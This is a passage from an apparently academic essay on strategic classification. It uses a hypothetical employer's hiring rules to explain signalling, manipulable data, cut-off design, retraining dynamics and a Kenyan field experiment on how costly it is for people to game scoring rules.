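The fourth premise sets a much higher requirement than an employer has to meet. Brackwater wants one rule for one set of costs. It might find a good one by luck or learn it from its support staff, who have seen what makes recruits better. But the staff's knowledge is causal, so only luck would give Brackwater a good rule without causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", and conclude that attempts to induce improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

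An organisation need not score only the causes of what it wants, because scoring an effect can also lead people to improve. A test mark is an effect of knowledge, and changing the mark teaches nobody anything, but scoring it leads people to study when studying is the easiest way to a higher mark. In a formal example by Miller and colleagues, the rule uses only a feature that is a consequence of the outcome. It still induces improvement if changing that feature together with a real cause is easier than changing it alone. A designer therefore needs to know how hard features are to change, as well as which ones cause the outcome.

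Kleinberg and Raghavan avoid the problem by assuming that the evaluator already knows how effort, features and outcome are connected. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) states this assumption explicitly, along with the assumption that people respond by changing their effort. A model that Hardt and others published in 2016, which treats every response as gaming, assumes instead that no feature causes the outcome, even indirectly, and neither approach derives its assumptions from the data.

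A more hopeful objection is that organisations can learn the causes by watching how people respond. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university where school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the university rewards grades, applicants study and later do better, but if it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit day and the link between cars and success weakens. A university that kept updating its formula would shift weight from cars to grades, and Bechavod and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model this process recovers the true effect of every feature. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) offers an algorithm that learns a rule to maximise people's outcomes without knowing in advance which actions they can take.

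These methods replace prior causal knowledge with something close to an experiment, which supports the view of Miller and colleagues that the knowledge has to come from somewhere. The model by Bechavod and colleagues assumes that the organisation sees the outcome of everyone who responds, but an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires. The methods also require the changes people make to be real, a limit that Bechavod and colleagues accept. If applicants lie about their experience, those who lied will do no better at work, and experience may look useless even if real experience helps a great deal.

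### Improvement that arises inside the model

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for improvement without first sorting features into causes and non-causes. It assumes that the share of people with given features who are qualified stays the same after people respond to the rule. If 30% of people with one set of features are qualified and 50% of people with a better set are, someone who moves from the first set to the second raises their own chance of being qualified from 30% to 50%. The improvement is called endogenous because it results from people's responses to the rule and the modeller does not add it separately.

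In this model, people below the pass mark who can reach it raise their score exactly to it, using whichever feature adds the most to the score for the effort. Who changes and how much they improve therefore depend on the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues designed a training method that takes this into account and tested it on four real datasets and a synthetic one. On US census data about income, 4,091 simulated people changed their features in response to an ordinary classifier, and 1,330 of them became qualified. With the new method, 2,640 changed and 2,310 of them became qualified, while the error rate fell from 40.6% to 6.4%. On another dataset, a method that treats all responses as gaming had a slightly lower error rate (15.5%) than theirs (15.8%).

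The researchers drew each simulated person's new outcome from the estimated shares and did not observe anyone learning. The results therefore show how well the method works if the assumption holds, but they cannot test the assumption.

Brackwater's ticketing line shows how this assumption can fail. Before applicants responded, 70% of those who named a program were able, compared with 30% of those who did not. If those shares stayed the same after applicants responded, an applicant who spent a minute adding the line would go from a 30% chance of being able to a 70% chance. Shrivastava and colleagues present their approach as needing no list of causal features, but assuming that the shares stay the same is itself a strong causal claim. They say their framework suits features such as skill investments and substantive credentials "rather than mere signals", and leave a causal separation of gaming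 from improvement to future work.

Other models explicitly include the choice between improving and gaming. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, describes people who can meet an organisation's criteria either way and who choose whichever takes the least money or effort. Accepting an additional criterion can therefore lead some people to game when they would have improved. An applicant who would have taken a demanding course to pass the work sample may buy an easy certificate if Brackwater accepts that instead. Naggita shows that choosing criteria to admit as many qualified people as possible, while admitting no unqualified ones, is computationally intractable in general. The modeller also has to specify in advance which actions count as improvement, so the model needs an answer to the causal question as an input.

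Time can favour improvement, because a skill lasts and a leaked answer usually does not. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people face a series of decisions, look ahead, and keep part of what they have gained. If improving costs c⁺ per unit and gaming costs c⁻, they never improve when

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

where β and γ, both below 1, capture how much people care about the future and how much of a gain persists. Suppose improving costs 3 and gaming 2. In a single round, people game. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, the effective cost of improving falls to 0.28 × 3 = 0.84, and a suitable series of rules may be able to induce it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports simulations in which people who never gamed did better over the long run than people who mixed gaming and improvement at random. Someone who applies to Brackwater once,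 with rent due next month, is closer to the single round.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

In all these models, the evaluator, or a modeller standing in for it, decides which outcome counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the evaluator as having an opinion about which kinds of effort to promote. Miller and colleagues also take the decision-maker's point of view, and note that people who call gaming bad and improvement good usually mean bad or good for whoever runs the system.

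There are sound reasons for this choice. Gaming can only be defined relative to a trait, and an employer knows better than its applicants what the job involves. Without a fixed target, nobody could show that one scoring rule works better than another. Gaming also affects people other than the evaluator. If a weak applicant gets onto Brackwater's shortlist with leaked answers, a stronger one loses the place and customers wait longer for help. Bambauer and Zarsky list accuracy, fairness between groups and efficiency among the values at stake. Some groups are less able or willing to game than others, and gaming and the efforts to counter it use up time and money on both sides.

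The fourth value Bambauer and Zarsky list is autonomy, since gaming gives people some control over how others judge them. They decline to rank the four values. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that gaming in insurance, health and welfare should count as a "legitimate and necessary act of agency, resistance, and contestation". The proposal is deliberately speculative, and it would protect people who lie to get a benefit unless it excluded misrepresentation. It is far more persuasive when applied to the family that gives up food stamps to avoid a high risk score.

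Evaluators also have their own interests. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, observe that technology companies often cite gaming as a reason to keep their systems secret, while some of them sell help that closely resembles gaming. The credit-scoring company FICO charges consumers for information about what affects their scores, and the dating app Tinder announced, then dropped, a paid coaching service to help users get more matches. A company that sells such help has a reason to keep its system hard to understand. Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices* summarises research finding that social media companies' rules on manipulation seemed to reflect commercial interests more than any coherent idea of deception. The researchers want content makers to have a say in those rules. The case for secrecy may be weak anyway. Cofone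 and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

An honest evaluator can still choose the wrong target. Miller and colleagues define improvement as a rise in whatever outcome the decision-maker has chosen. Under this definition, if Brackwater chooses tickets closed per week, an applicant improves by learning to send stock replies but not by learning to trace a fault to its source.

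Even if the evaluator chooses the trait to be measured, it need not be the one to decide which responses are wrong. Once Brackwater has said that it wants people who can solve customers' problems, whether a course makes applicants better at this is a question of fact, and an outsider can check the firm's answer. Whether applicants may reword a truthful résumé is a separate question, and the firm is only one of the parties with an interest in it. An employer's view deserves more weight than a welfare agency's, because applicants who dislike one firm's test can usually apply to another firm, while a family under investigation cannot choose a different agency.

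## When responses hide ability and when they reveal it

Gaming can make it either harder or easier for an employer to tell able applicants from the rest. At Brackwater, the line about a ticketing program became a weaker sign of ability when many weak applicants added it, but it would have become a stronger one if most of those adding it had been able. Two arguments from economics explain these opposite results. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how effort that people make only to be chosen can reveal their ability. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) showed how such effort can make data less informative, and concluded that an organisation may do best to give its data less weight than a regression would.

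### Effort as a signal

In Spence's model, an employer finds out how productive people are only after hiring them. Before that, it sees some things that applicants cannot change, such as their age, and others that they can, such as their education. Making such a change takes money and time and can be unpleasant. It becomes a signal, meaning an observable action that carries information, only if this burden is smaller for able people than for others.

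Suppose Brackwater invites applicants to write a tailored application explaining how they would trace three faults in its software. Being taken for able is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant. Writing the application takes an able applicant 6 units and anyone else 14, because people who don't understand the faults need far longer to write something convincing. An able applicant gains 10 − 6 = 4 units by sending one, while anyone else would lose 4. Only able applicants therefore send one, and Brackwater can tell exactly who is able, even if writing the application taught nobody anything.

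The argument rests on these premises:

1. Brackwater sees the application but not the ability.
2. The application costs able people less than it costs others.
3. The value of being taken for able lies between the two costs.
4. Brackwater's belief that senders are able survives what it learns about them once they are at work.

Spence calls beliefs that meet the last condition self-confirming. He labels the second premise critical, but it is not enough without the third. If the application cost the able 6 and others 9, it would still cost the able less, but everybody would send one.

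A signal can also demand more effort than it needs to. Brackwater would learn just as much from a shorter application that took others effort worth slightly over 10, and the able would spend only about 4.3 (six fourteenths of 10). The firm's records would give it no reason to shorten the application, since the longer one separates the two groups perfectly. Applicants might prefer that Brackwater read no applications at all. If half of them are able and Brackwater treats everyone as average, each gets something worth 5. With the full application, the able end up with 4 and the others with nothing. Spence's own example has the same feature, though he accepts that sorting people into the right jobs has a value that should be weighed against the waste.

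Two groups with identical abilities and costs can face different requirements. In Spence's example, a unit of education costs 1 for less productive people and 0.5 for more productive people, and being recognised as productive raises pay by 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two types. An employer that judges men and women separately could settle on 1.1 units for men and 1.9 for women. The employer's experience would not correct this difference, because in both groups everyone who met the requirement would turn out to be productive.

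### When a tool makes the signal cheaper

Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of the tailored application to 1 for everyone. Everyone sends one, so Brackwater can't use it to tell able applicants from weak ones. Applicants still can't safely stop sending it. If half of them are able, Brackwater treats a sender as average, which is worth 5, but it may assume that anyone who sends nothing is weak. Avoiding that is worth the cost of 1. Spence foresaw such "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information", and noted that they can arise even when costs have no connection with ability.

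Making the costs equal is an extreme case. If the tool cut them to 4 for the able and 5 for others, everyone would send the standard application, but Brackwater could ask for more. An application slightly over twice as demanding would cost others just over 10 and the able just over 8. It would separate the two groups as well as before, but the able would spend nearly twice the 4.3 they needed without the tool. Vaccari (2026) finds the same effect in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, using a model where companies sell AI assistance to applicants. Easier imitation raises the standard that able people have to meet, and the extra work can outweigh what the tool saves.

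In these examples, the able applicants' minimum spending is 10 times the ratio of their cost to other people's, so a tool that halved both costs would not change it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) derives a more general formula for models with constant elasticities. When signals fully reveal ability, they use up a share r/(r + a) of the surplus, where r is the percentage rise in reward for a 1% rise in perceived ability and a is the corresponding measure of how fast the cost advantage grows with ability. If r and a are both 1, that share is half. If a falls to a third, it rises to three quarters.

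Asking applicants for more does not always reveal ability. Vaccari assumes that assistance saves weaker applicants more effort, so they find a subscription worth buying for a less ambitious letter than abler applicants do. Over some range of quality, a weaker applicant with the tool can then improve a letter with less effort than an abler one writing by hand. This violates Spence's critical premise, so a slightly better letter in that range is no sign of ability. Able applicants would have to write a much better one to stand out. If being recognized is not worth the extra effort, they write by hand and send letters of the same quality as those weaker applicants produce with the tool. Field evidence is needed to tell which of these outcomes has occurred in practice. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), for example, estimates that employers would hire fewer high-ability workers if they lost the signal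 altogether.

### When some people are better at gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2021) do not assume that responding is easier for the able. In their model people differ in two hidden ways. A person's natural action, n, is what the data would show if nothing depended on it, such as the mark an applicant would get on Brackwater's troubleshooting test if the firm ignored the result. Gaming ability, g, is how far the person moves the data for a given reward. It covers skill, money, help from others and willingness to cheat. The organisation wants to know n, but sees only one number, x:

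x = n + m × b × g

The weight b is how much the organisation's estimate of the applicant rises for each extra point of x, and m is how easily anyone can manipulate the data. The equation follows if each further point of padding takes more effort than the last and people stop when another point would not be worth the effort. It treats all such effort as gaming, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's model does not.

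In this example, m is 1, and n and g are in standard deviations from the average applicant, since Brackwater can subtract any padding that everyone adds. One applicant is a standard deviation above average at troubleshooting and average at gaming, and another is the reverse. If b is 1, both show a 1 and the firm can't tell them apart. If b is 0.5, the good troubleshooter still shows a 1, but the good gamer has less reason to pad and shows only 0.5.

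Halving the weight therefore makes the data more accurate, but it also makes the estimate respond less to real differences. To compare the two effects, Frankel and Kartik measure an organisation's loss as the average squared gap between its estimate, b × x, and n. Substituting for x, the gap is

b(n + bg) − n = b²g − (1 − b)n

If n and g are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average of its square is

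loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The term (1 − b)² comes from underweighting real differences in ability. The term b⁴ comes from gaming, where b enters twice because it determines both how much people pad and how much the padding counts.

The loss also divides into information loss and misallocation loss, and this division is more useful for judging a rule. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the organisation made the best possible linear use of the data it has. Here it equals b²/(1 + b²). Misallocation loss is the extra error from using those data in some other way. The table gives both for four rules.

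| Rule | Weight b | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rule reached by repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The naive rule comes from records made before anyone had a reason to game. In those records x equals n exactly, so a regression gives x a weight of 1. Once the rule is in use, half of the variation in x comes from gaming, and the firm does no better than if it had ignored the data and treated everyone as average. This loss is an example of Goodhart's law, and its size depends on the chosen variances.

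A more alert firm would collect new data and estimate again. With these variances, a regression on data from people who were responding to a weight b gives a new weight of 1/(1 + b²). Starting from 1, Brackwater would move to 0.5. Applicants would then game less, the test would look more reliable, and the next estimate would be 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.68, where the regression gives the same weight that applicants were responding to. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. In practice Brackwater would find it harder to reach, because it can check ability only among the people it hires.

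### Why the best rule underuses the data

The firm would have a smaller loss if it set the weight slightly below the fixed point. Its statisticians would see no reason to do so, because at the fixed point the firm is already making the best use of the data it has. Frankel and Kartik explain this by comparing how a small cut in the weight affects each kind of loss. Misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so it barely rises at first. Information loss falls straight away, because people game less. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.65 adds 0.004 to misallocation loss but takes about 0.021 off information loss.

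As the weight falls further, misallocation loss grows faster. At 0.59 the two effects balance, and lowering the weight to 0.55 would slightly increase the total loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is above zero and below every positive fixed point, whatever the variances and however n and g are correlated. Their proof covers only linear rules, which they acknowledge is a restriction, so it doesn't apply to a cut-off like Brackwater's.

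The best rule is hard to keep because new data always make it look like a mistake. With the weight at 0.59, a regression on the new data would give 0.74. If Brackwater switched to 0.74 while applicants still expected 0.59, its loss would fall to 0.26 for that round. Once applicants learned of the change, they would game more, and the loss would rise to 0.37, which is worse than at the fixed point. The firm therefore has to commit to 0.59 in advance and keep it, even though its analysts can show every year that a change would reduce the loss for that round.

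When employers compete, a firm that shows restraint does worse than it could, and the benefit goes mostly to others. Suppose applicants prepare for the job market as a whole, where most firms use 0.68. If Brackwater alone drops to 0.59, applicants game just as much as before. The firm gets no better information and uses what it has less well, so its loss rises from about 0.32 to 0.33. If all the other firms kept to 0.59, Brackwater could gain by quietly using 0.74, since one small firm's rule would hardly affect how people prepare.

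Frankel and Kartik make this argument about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admission tests. They expect such markets to end up at the fixed point, and suggest that more competition among colleges could make admissions less accurate. Government intervention or collusion could improve on this. When people respond to one organisation's own rule, as they do with Google's search rankings, that organisation is better able to put less weight on the data. In an earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If other employers began to use Brackwater's test results, applicants would have more reason to game the test, and Brackwater could learn less from it.

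The best weight also depends on what else the organisation cares about, since the loss formula measures only accuracy. An employer that wanted applicants to waste less time on gaming would choose an even lower weight, while one that valued the extra effort for its own sake might choose a higher one.

### The premise that separates the two arguments

The response is pure gaming in both Spence's example and the model by Frankel and Kartik, yet in Spence's example it can reveal ability perfectly. The table compares the premises.

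| | Spence's argument | The argument of Frankel and Kartik |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer wants to know | Ability | Natural action |
| Hidden differences between people | Ability, which also determines the cost of responding | Natural action and gaming ability |
| Who responds most | Able people | People who are good at gaming |
| Effect of the response on the trait | None | None |
| Information once beliefs or weights have settled | Complete, if the requirement is in the right range | Partial |

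Whether responses hide or reveal ability depends on who finds it easy to respond. Spence's condition, that responding is easier for people with more ability, is called "single crossing" in economics. Frankel and Kartik note that where it holds in full, repeatedly re-estimating the rule can lead to one that identifies everyone correctly, and an organisation concerned only with accuracy has no reason to underuse its data. The condition fails in their own model because one observed number reflects two hidden characteristics, so a high x may come from someone good at troubleshooting or someone good at gaming the measure.

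Gaming causes a loss of information only when some people add more points to x than others for reasons unconnected with ability. If everyone had the same gaming ability, they would all add the same number of points, and the employer could subtract that number, however large, and recover n exactly.

Spence allowed for this too, noting that random variation in costs would stop an employer from distinguishing people perfectly. His example can show how much variation a signal tolerates. Suppose Brackwater has 500 able applicants and 500 others. The tailored application costs 6 for 450 of the able and for 50 of the others, who perhaps have a friend in recruitment, and 14 for everyone else. If those with the low cost send one, 90% of senders are able, compared with 10% of the rest, so sending one raises an applicant's apparent chance of being able by 80 percentage points. If value is proportional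 to that chance, the increase is worth 8, which justifies a cost of 6 but not 14, so the application still signals ability, with some errors.

If 350 of the able and 150 of the others had the low cost, applying would raise a person's apparent chance of being able only from 30% to 70%. That increase is worth 4, less than the low cost of 6, so nobody would apply and the signal would disappear, even though costs still favour the able.

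The same feature can also be informative for one job but not another. Spence points out that a signal may cost less for people with more of one kind of ability, but not for people with more of another. The tailored application might identify good troubleshooters but reveal little about who will stay patient with an angry customer.

### When gaming skill is useful or goes with ability

Frankel and Kartik's advice depends on the organisation wanting only n, but Brackwater may well have some use for g. An applicant who learns what the filter rewards by trying different résumés and comparing the results has done something close to troubleshooting. The software could not distinguish that applicant from one who did no troubleshooting and was told by a cousin in recruitment.

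To allow for this, Frankel and Kartik let the employer look for a mixture of the two characteristics, with a share k of the weight on gaming ability and 1 − k on natural action. A higher b makes x a worse guide to n but a better guide to g, because more of the variation in x then comes from gaming. If n and g are uncorrelated, the employer should still underuse the data when k is below

1 − (√(1 + 4m) − 1)/(2m)

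When m is 1, this threshold is about 0.38. An employer that gives gaming ability a larger share should instead make its rule more sensitive than the fixed point, to bring out differences in gaming. At the threshold, repeated re-estimation gives the best rule. The threshold does not depend on how widely people vary in either characteristic, but it is higher where data are easier to manipulate.

The correlation between ability and gaming skill matters even if the employer has no use for gaming skill. When abler people also tend to be better at gaming, padding raises the scores of those who should score higher, and the model comes closer to Spence's. With the variances and m still at 1, a correlation of 0.5 between n and g reduces the loss under the best rule from 0.29 to 0.15, while a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 0.43. The best weight hardly changes, at 0.61 and 0.56 respectively. Frankel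 and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, since richer families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible among online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Commitment can matter most when the correlation is strongly negative. In one extreme case, the fixed point is almost worthless and the best committed rule is almost perfect.

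Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested how these effects combine in Brazil. The government had created a national exam, the ENEM, to measure the quality of secondary schools, and many pupils therefore took it with little at stake. From 2009 to 2017, selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, at different times in different states. The researchers could therefore compare similar pupils who took the same exam when the stakes were low and when they were high. They limited the sample to final-year pupils who were likely to take the exam whatever the stakes.

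When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school pupils widened by about 10%, because private school pupils did better. Their improvement was especially large at schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. The correlation between scores and whether students stayed at college and graduated also rose, by roughly 10% to 30% depending on the outcome, although critics of coaching would expect scores to become a worse guide to ability. This correlation rose even among students on the same courses, so high scorers getting into better universities does not fully explain the increase. Results for earnings were inconclusive, because the data came too early in people's careers.

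Reyes and colleagues suggest that preparing well for an exam may reflect an ability to learn or a willingness to work, which also help at university. The private school pupils improved on a wide range of skills, with larger gains on those that best predicted success at college. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik, who leave open whether gaming makes data more or less informative about the outcomes an organisation cares about. It also counts against assuming that the low-stakes score is always more accurate, since some pupils with nothing to gain may not have tried.

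The result is a poor guide to features that people can change with little work. Preparing for a two-day exam covering four subjects and an essay takes months of study, some of which probably improves the applicant's ability. Adding a line to a résumé doesn't require persistence or an ability to learn. Even in Brazil, the more informative scores had the drawback of favouring private-school pupils. Private schools taught 14% of secondary pupils in 2009 but already supplied 47% of entrants to federal universities, and the wider gap in scores gave their pupils access to more selective courses.

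## Scoring rules that anticipate the response

One way to allow for people's responses when choosing a rule is to put less weight on data they can manipulate, as Frankel and Kartik recommend. Strategic classification is the same problem for yes-or-no decisions, where an organisation looks for the rule that will sort people most accurately after they have responded to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues modelled this as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

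The game has two players, the Jury and the Contestant, who stands for everyone the Jury will judge. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant can then change those features, but changes take money or effort, so the Contestant makes them only if acceptance is worth it. The Jury succeeds when its decision matches the one a true standard would give for the person's original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one player commits to a move before the other responds. Hardt and colleagues call the Jury's best possible result the strategic maximum.

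### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose Brackwater invites everyone who reaches a cut-off on a single test. An applicant's true score is the score they would get if nothing depended on the test. There are ten applicants at each true score from 0 to 99, and those with 60 or more are qualified. Applicants can raise their test scores by gaming, which doesn't make them more qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant and each extra point takes effort valued at 0.1, so adding more than 10 points isn't worth the effort.

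A cut-off of 60 admits everyone with a true score of 50 or more, although only those with 60 or more are qualified. A cut-off of 70 admits exactly the qualified applicants, because only they can reach it. However, a qualified applicant with a true score of 62 must now spend 0.8 to be accepted.

| Cut-off | Lowest true score admitted | Unqualified people admitted | Effort by unqualified people | Effort by qualified people |
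|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Applicants spend a total of 55 units of effort on padding, no matter which cut-off Brackwater chooses. A stricter cut-off only shifts that effort from applicants who should fail to applicants who should pass.

Brackwater could find the right cut-off because it knew how much each extra point cost the people it assessed. If a point cost 0.05, people could add 20, and a cut-off of 70 would admit everyone who started with at least 50. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the Jury knows the costs. In one version of their game, the Jury also knows the true standard and the distribution of features. In another, it has to learn these from labelled examples.

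With many features, even a nearly optimal rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They found an efficient method for separable costs, under which the best rule is always a cut-off on some combined scale. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs seem unrealistic, because they imply that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. This is harmless with a single test score, since anyone can score lower without effort. But suppose one applicant has a high mark and one year's experience, and another has a low mark and five years' experience. Each would have to work to match the other, yet under separable costs one of them could do so for free.

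### Why retraining can stop short of the best rule

Many organisations keep retraining their rule on new data instead of working out responses in advance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this cycle as part of performative prediction, their term for cases where using a prediction changes the data it is about. A rule is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, as with the fixed point described by Frankel and Kartik. A rule is best if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce.

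Suppose Brackwater starts with a cut-off of 60 and later learns the true scores of the people it admitted. Everyone with a true score from 50 to 60 now shows exactly 60, and 100 of these 110 people are unqualified. Raising the cut-off to 61 would seem to keep out those 100 while wrongly rejecting only the ten who are qualified. But once the new cut-off is in force, everyone with a true score from 51 to 61 shows 61, and by the same analysis Brackwater would raise it to 62.

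Brackwater raises the cut-off one point at a time until it reaches 65. Of the 110 people who then show exactly 65, 60 are qualified and 50 are not. Moving to 66 would seem to reject more good applicants than bad ones, so Brackwater stops, still admitting 50 unqualified people. It wrongly assumes that everyone who shows 65 would still show 65 if the cut-off rose. All but ten would pad their scores a little more to reach 66, and those ten would be the least able.

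Every whole-number cut-off from 65 to 70 is stable in this example, but 70 is the best. A higher cut-off can undo the progress. At 71, the ten applicants with a true score of 60 give up trying to reach the cut-off and show 60. If Brackwater found out that they were qualified, retraining would move the cut-off back to 60 and let in everyone with a true score of 50 or more.

Perdomo and colleagues identified conditions under which repeated retraining settles. Without them, it may swing back and forth, as it does in a simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), with settings chosen to make manipulation matter a great deal. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining reduced this to about 1,500, the next round raised it back to about 4,200, and the process never settled.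 A rule chosen to perform well after people responded had an error of about 7.

Retraining a scoring rule faster may not stop people from gaming it. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt whatever strategies have been working. They find that faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified borrowers who fake their information prevail.

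### Who pays for the accuracy

At a cut-off of 70, Brackwater's list has no mistakes, but qualified applicants must spend effort to get onto it. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden. They proved that, in their model, a rule that serves the organisation better after people respond also increases the burden. In the example, raising the cut-off from 60 to 65 removes 50 mistakes and adds 15 units of effort for qualified applicants. Raising it from 65 to 70 removes another 50 mistakes but adds 40 units of effort. An organisation that counted applicants' effort as well as its own mistakes might therefore choose a cut-off below 70.

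Now suppose that for half the applicants at each true score, each added point has a cost of 0.2 instead of 0.1, perhaps because they work long hours and can't afford coaching. They can add only five points, so at a cut-off of 70 they need a true score of 65. Brackwater rejects 25 qualified people from this high-cost group and none from the low-cost group. With a cut-off of 65, it judges the high-cost group correctly but admits 25 unqualified people from the low-cost group. With a cut-off of 67, it admits 15 unqualified people from the low-cost group and rejects ten qualified people from the high-cost group.

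In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) found that no single cut-off is right for both groups when people in one group must spend more money or effort to raise their scores. The organisation's best rule then wrongly rejects some people from that group and wrongly admits some from the other. The usual fairness rules do not necessarily remove the problem. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies finding that this inequality can widen disparities even when the organisation has to meet a fairness constraint.

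The measured burden depends on how one counts people who give up. As *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explains, Milli and colleagues count the least effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, even if they never make that effort. Someone in the high-cost group with a true score of 62 would need eight more points at 0.2 each, so the burden is 1.6. The 2020 paper counts only the effort people actually make, which for this person is zero. Its measure is useful for adding up wasted effort, but it records no loss for a qualified applicant whom the rule shuts out.

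### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

Organisations have to find out how hard it is for people to change their features. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with the Busara Center in Nairobi, then tested whether a rule that took it into account led to better decisions. They modelled the experiment on the lending apps common in Kenya, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them.

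The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded over a thousand facts about phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the researchers offered a randomly chosen amount for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few amounts were negative. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to them.

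They assumed that each further change is harder than the last, which leads to a simple formula:

change in behaviour = payment per action ÷ cost

The estimated cost was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, in cents per action squared. An extra cent per action would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week (1 ÷ 0.035) but make only about two more calls. Incoming texts and calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones. Participants at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, the same ratio as between the two groups of applicants in the cut-off example.

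The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule for each of several characteristics, including income and performance on an intelligence test. They trained the ordinary rule on natural behaviour using LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features. For the other rule, which they call strategy-robust, they chose weights that would predict well after people had changed their behaviour as the estimated costs implied. The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and took off 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule still paid 0.542 cents for each call but cut the penalty for texts to 0.107 cents, because texts are so easy to change. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

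In the last phase, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. The experiment randomized the target, the rule, and whether participants saw the formula along with a calculator for working out their pay. The table shows the typical difference in dollars, pooled across all targets, between what each rule paid people and what they should have received given their real characteristics.

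| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to respond, because it is designed to allow for a response. When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, its error was only 5% lower, which could easily be due to chance. Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. If an organisation switched to the robust rule when it disclosed its formula, its error would increase by only 9.3%.

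These percentages are less certain than the direction of the result. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), put them at 17% and under 8%. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they favoured targets for which the two rules differed enough, so the gain may be larger than for a target picked at random. The features also explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores. The experiment is evidence about gaming rather than improvement, because making more calls for a week does not make someone a high earner.

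Still, the robust rule compares favourably with two simpler defences. One is to drop every feature that people can easily change. In simulations with the Kenyan data, this made rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate, because an easily changed feature can still carry useful information. The other is to keep retraining the rule. Retraining came close to matching the robust rule after about four rounds, but then its results declined, and for intelligence they ended up worse than with no retraining.

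Few employers could pay people at random to change their résumés, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, a few of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each offer. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but a rule for income based on them still achieved most of the simulated gain. It cut the predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. The guesses made no real difference for intelligence.

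### Lotteries and ladders

A cut-off encourages padding because one point can turn a rejection into an acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* extends the game to rules that give each person a probability of acceptance. Suppose Brackwater gives applicants a 5% chance for every point above 50, up to certainty at 70. An extra point is now worth at most 0.05 and still costs 0.1, so nobody pads. An applicant with a true score of 62 has a 60% chance of acceptance without padding, whether padding would cost them 0.1 or 0.2 a point.

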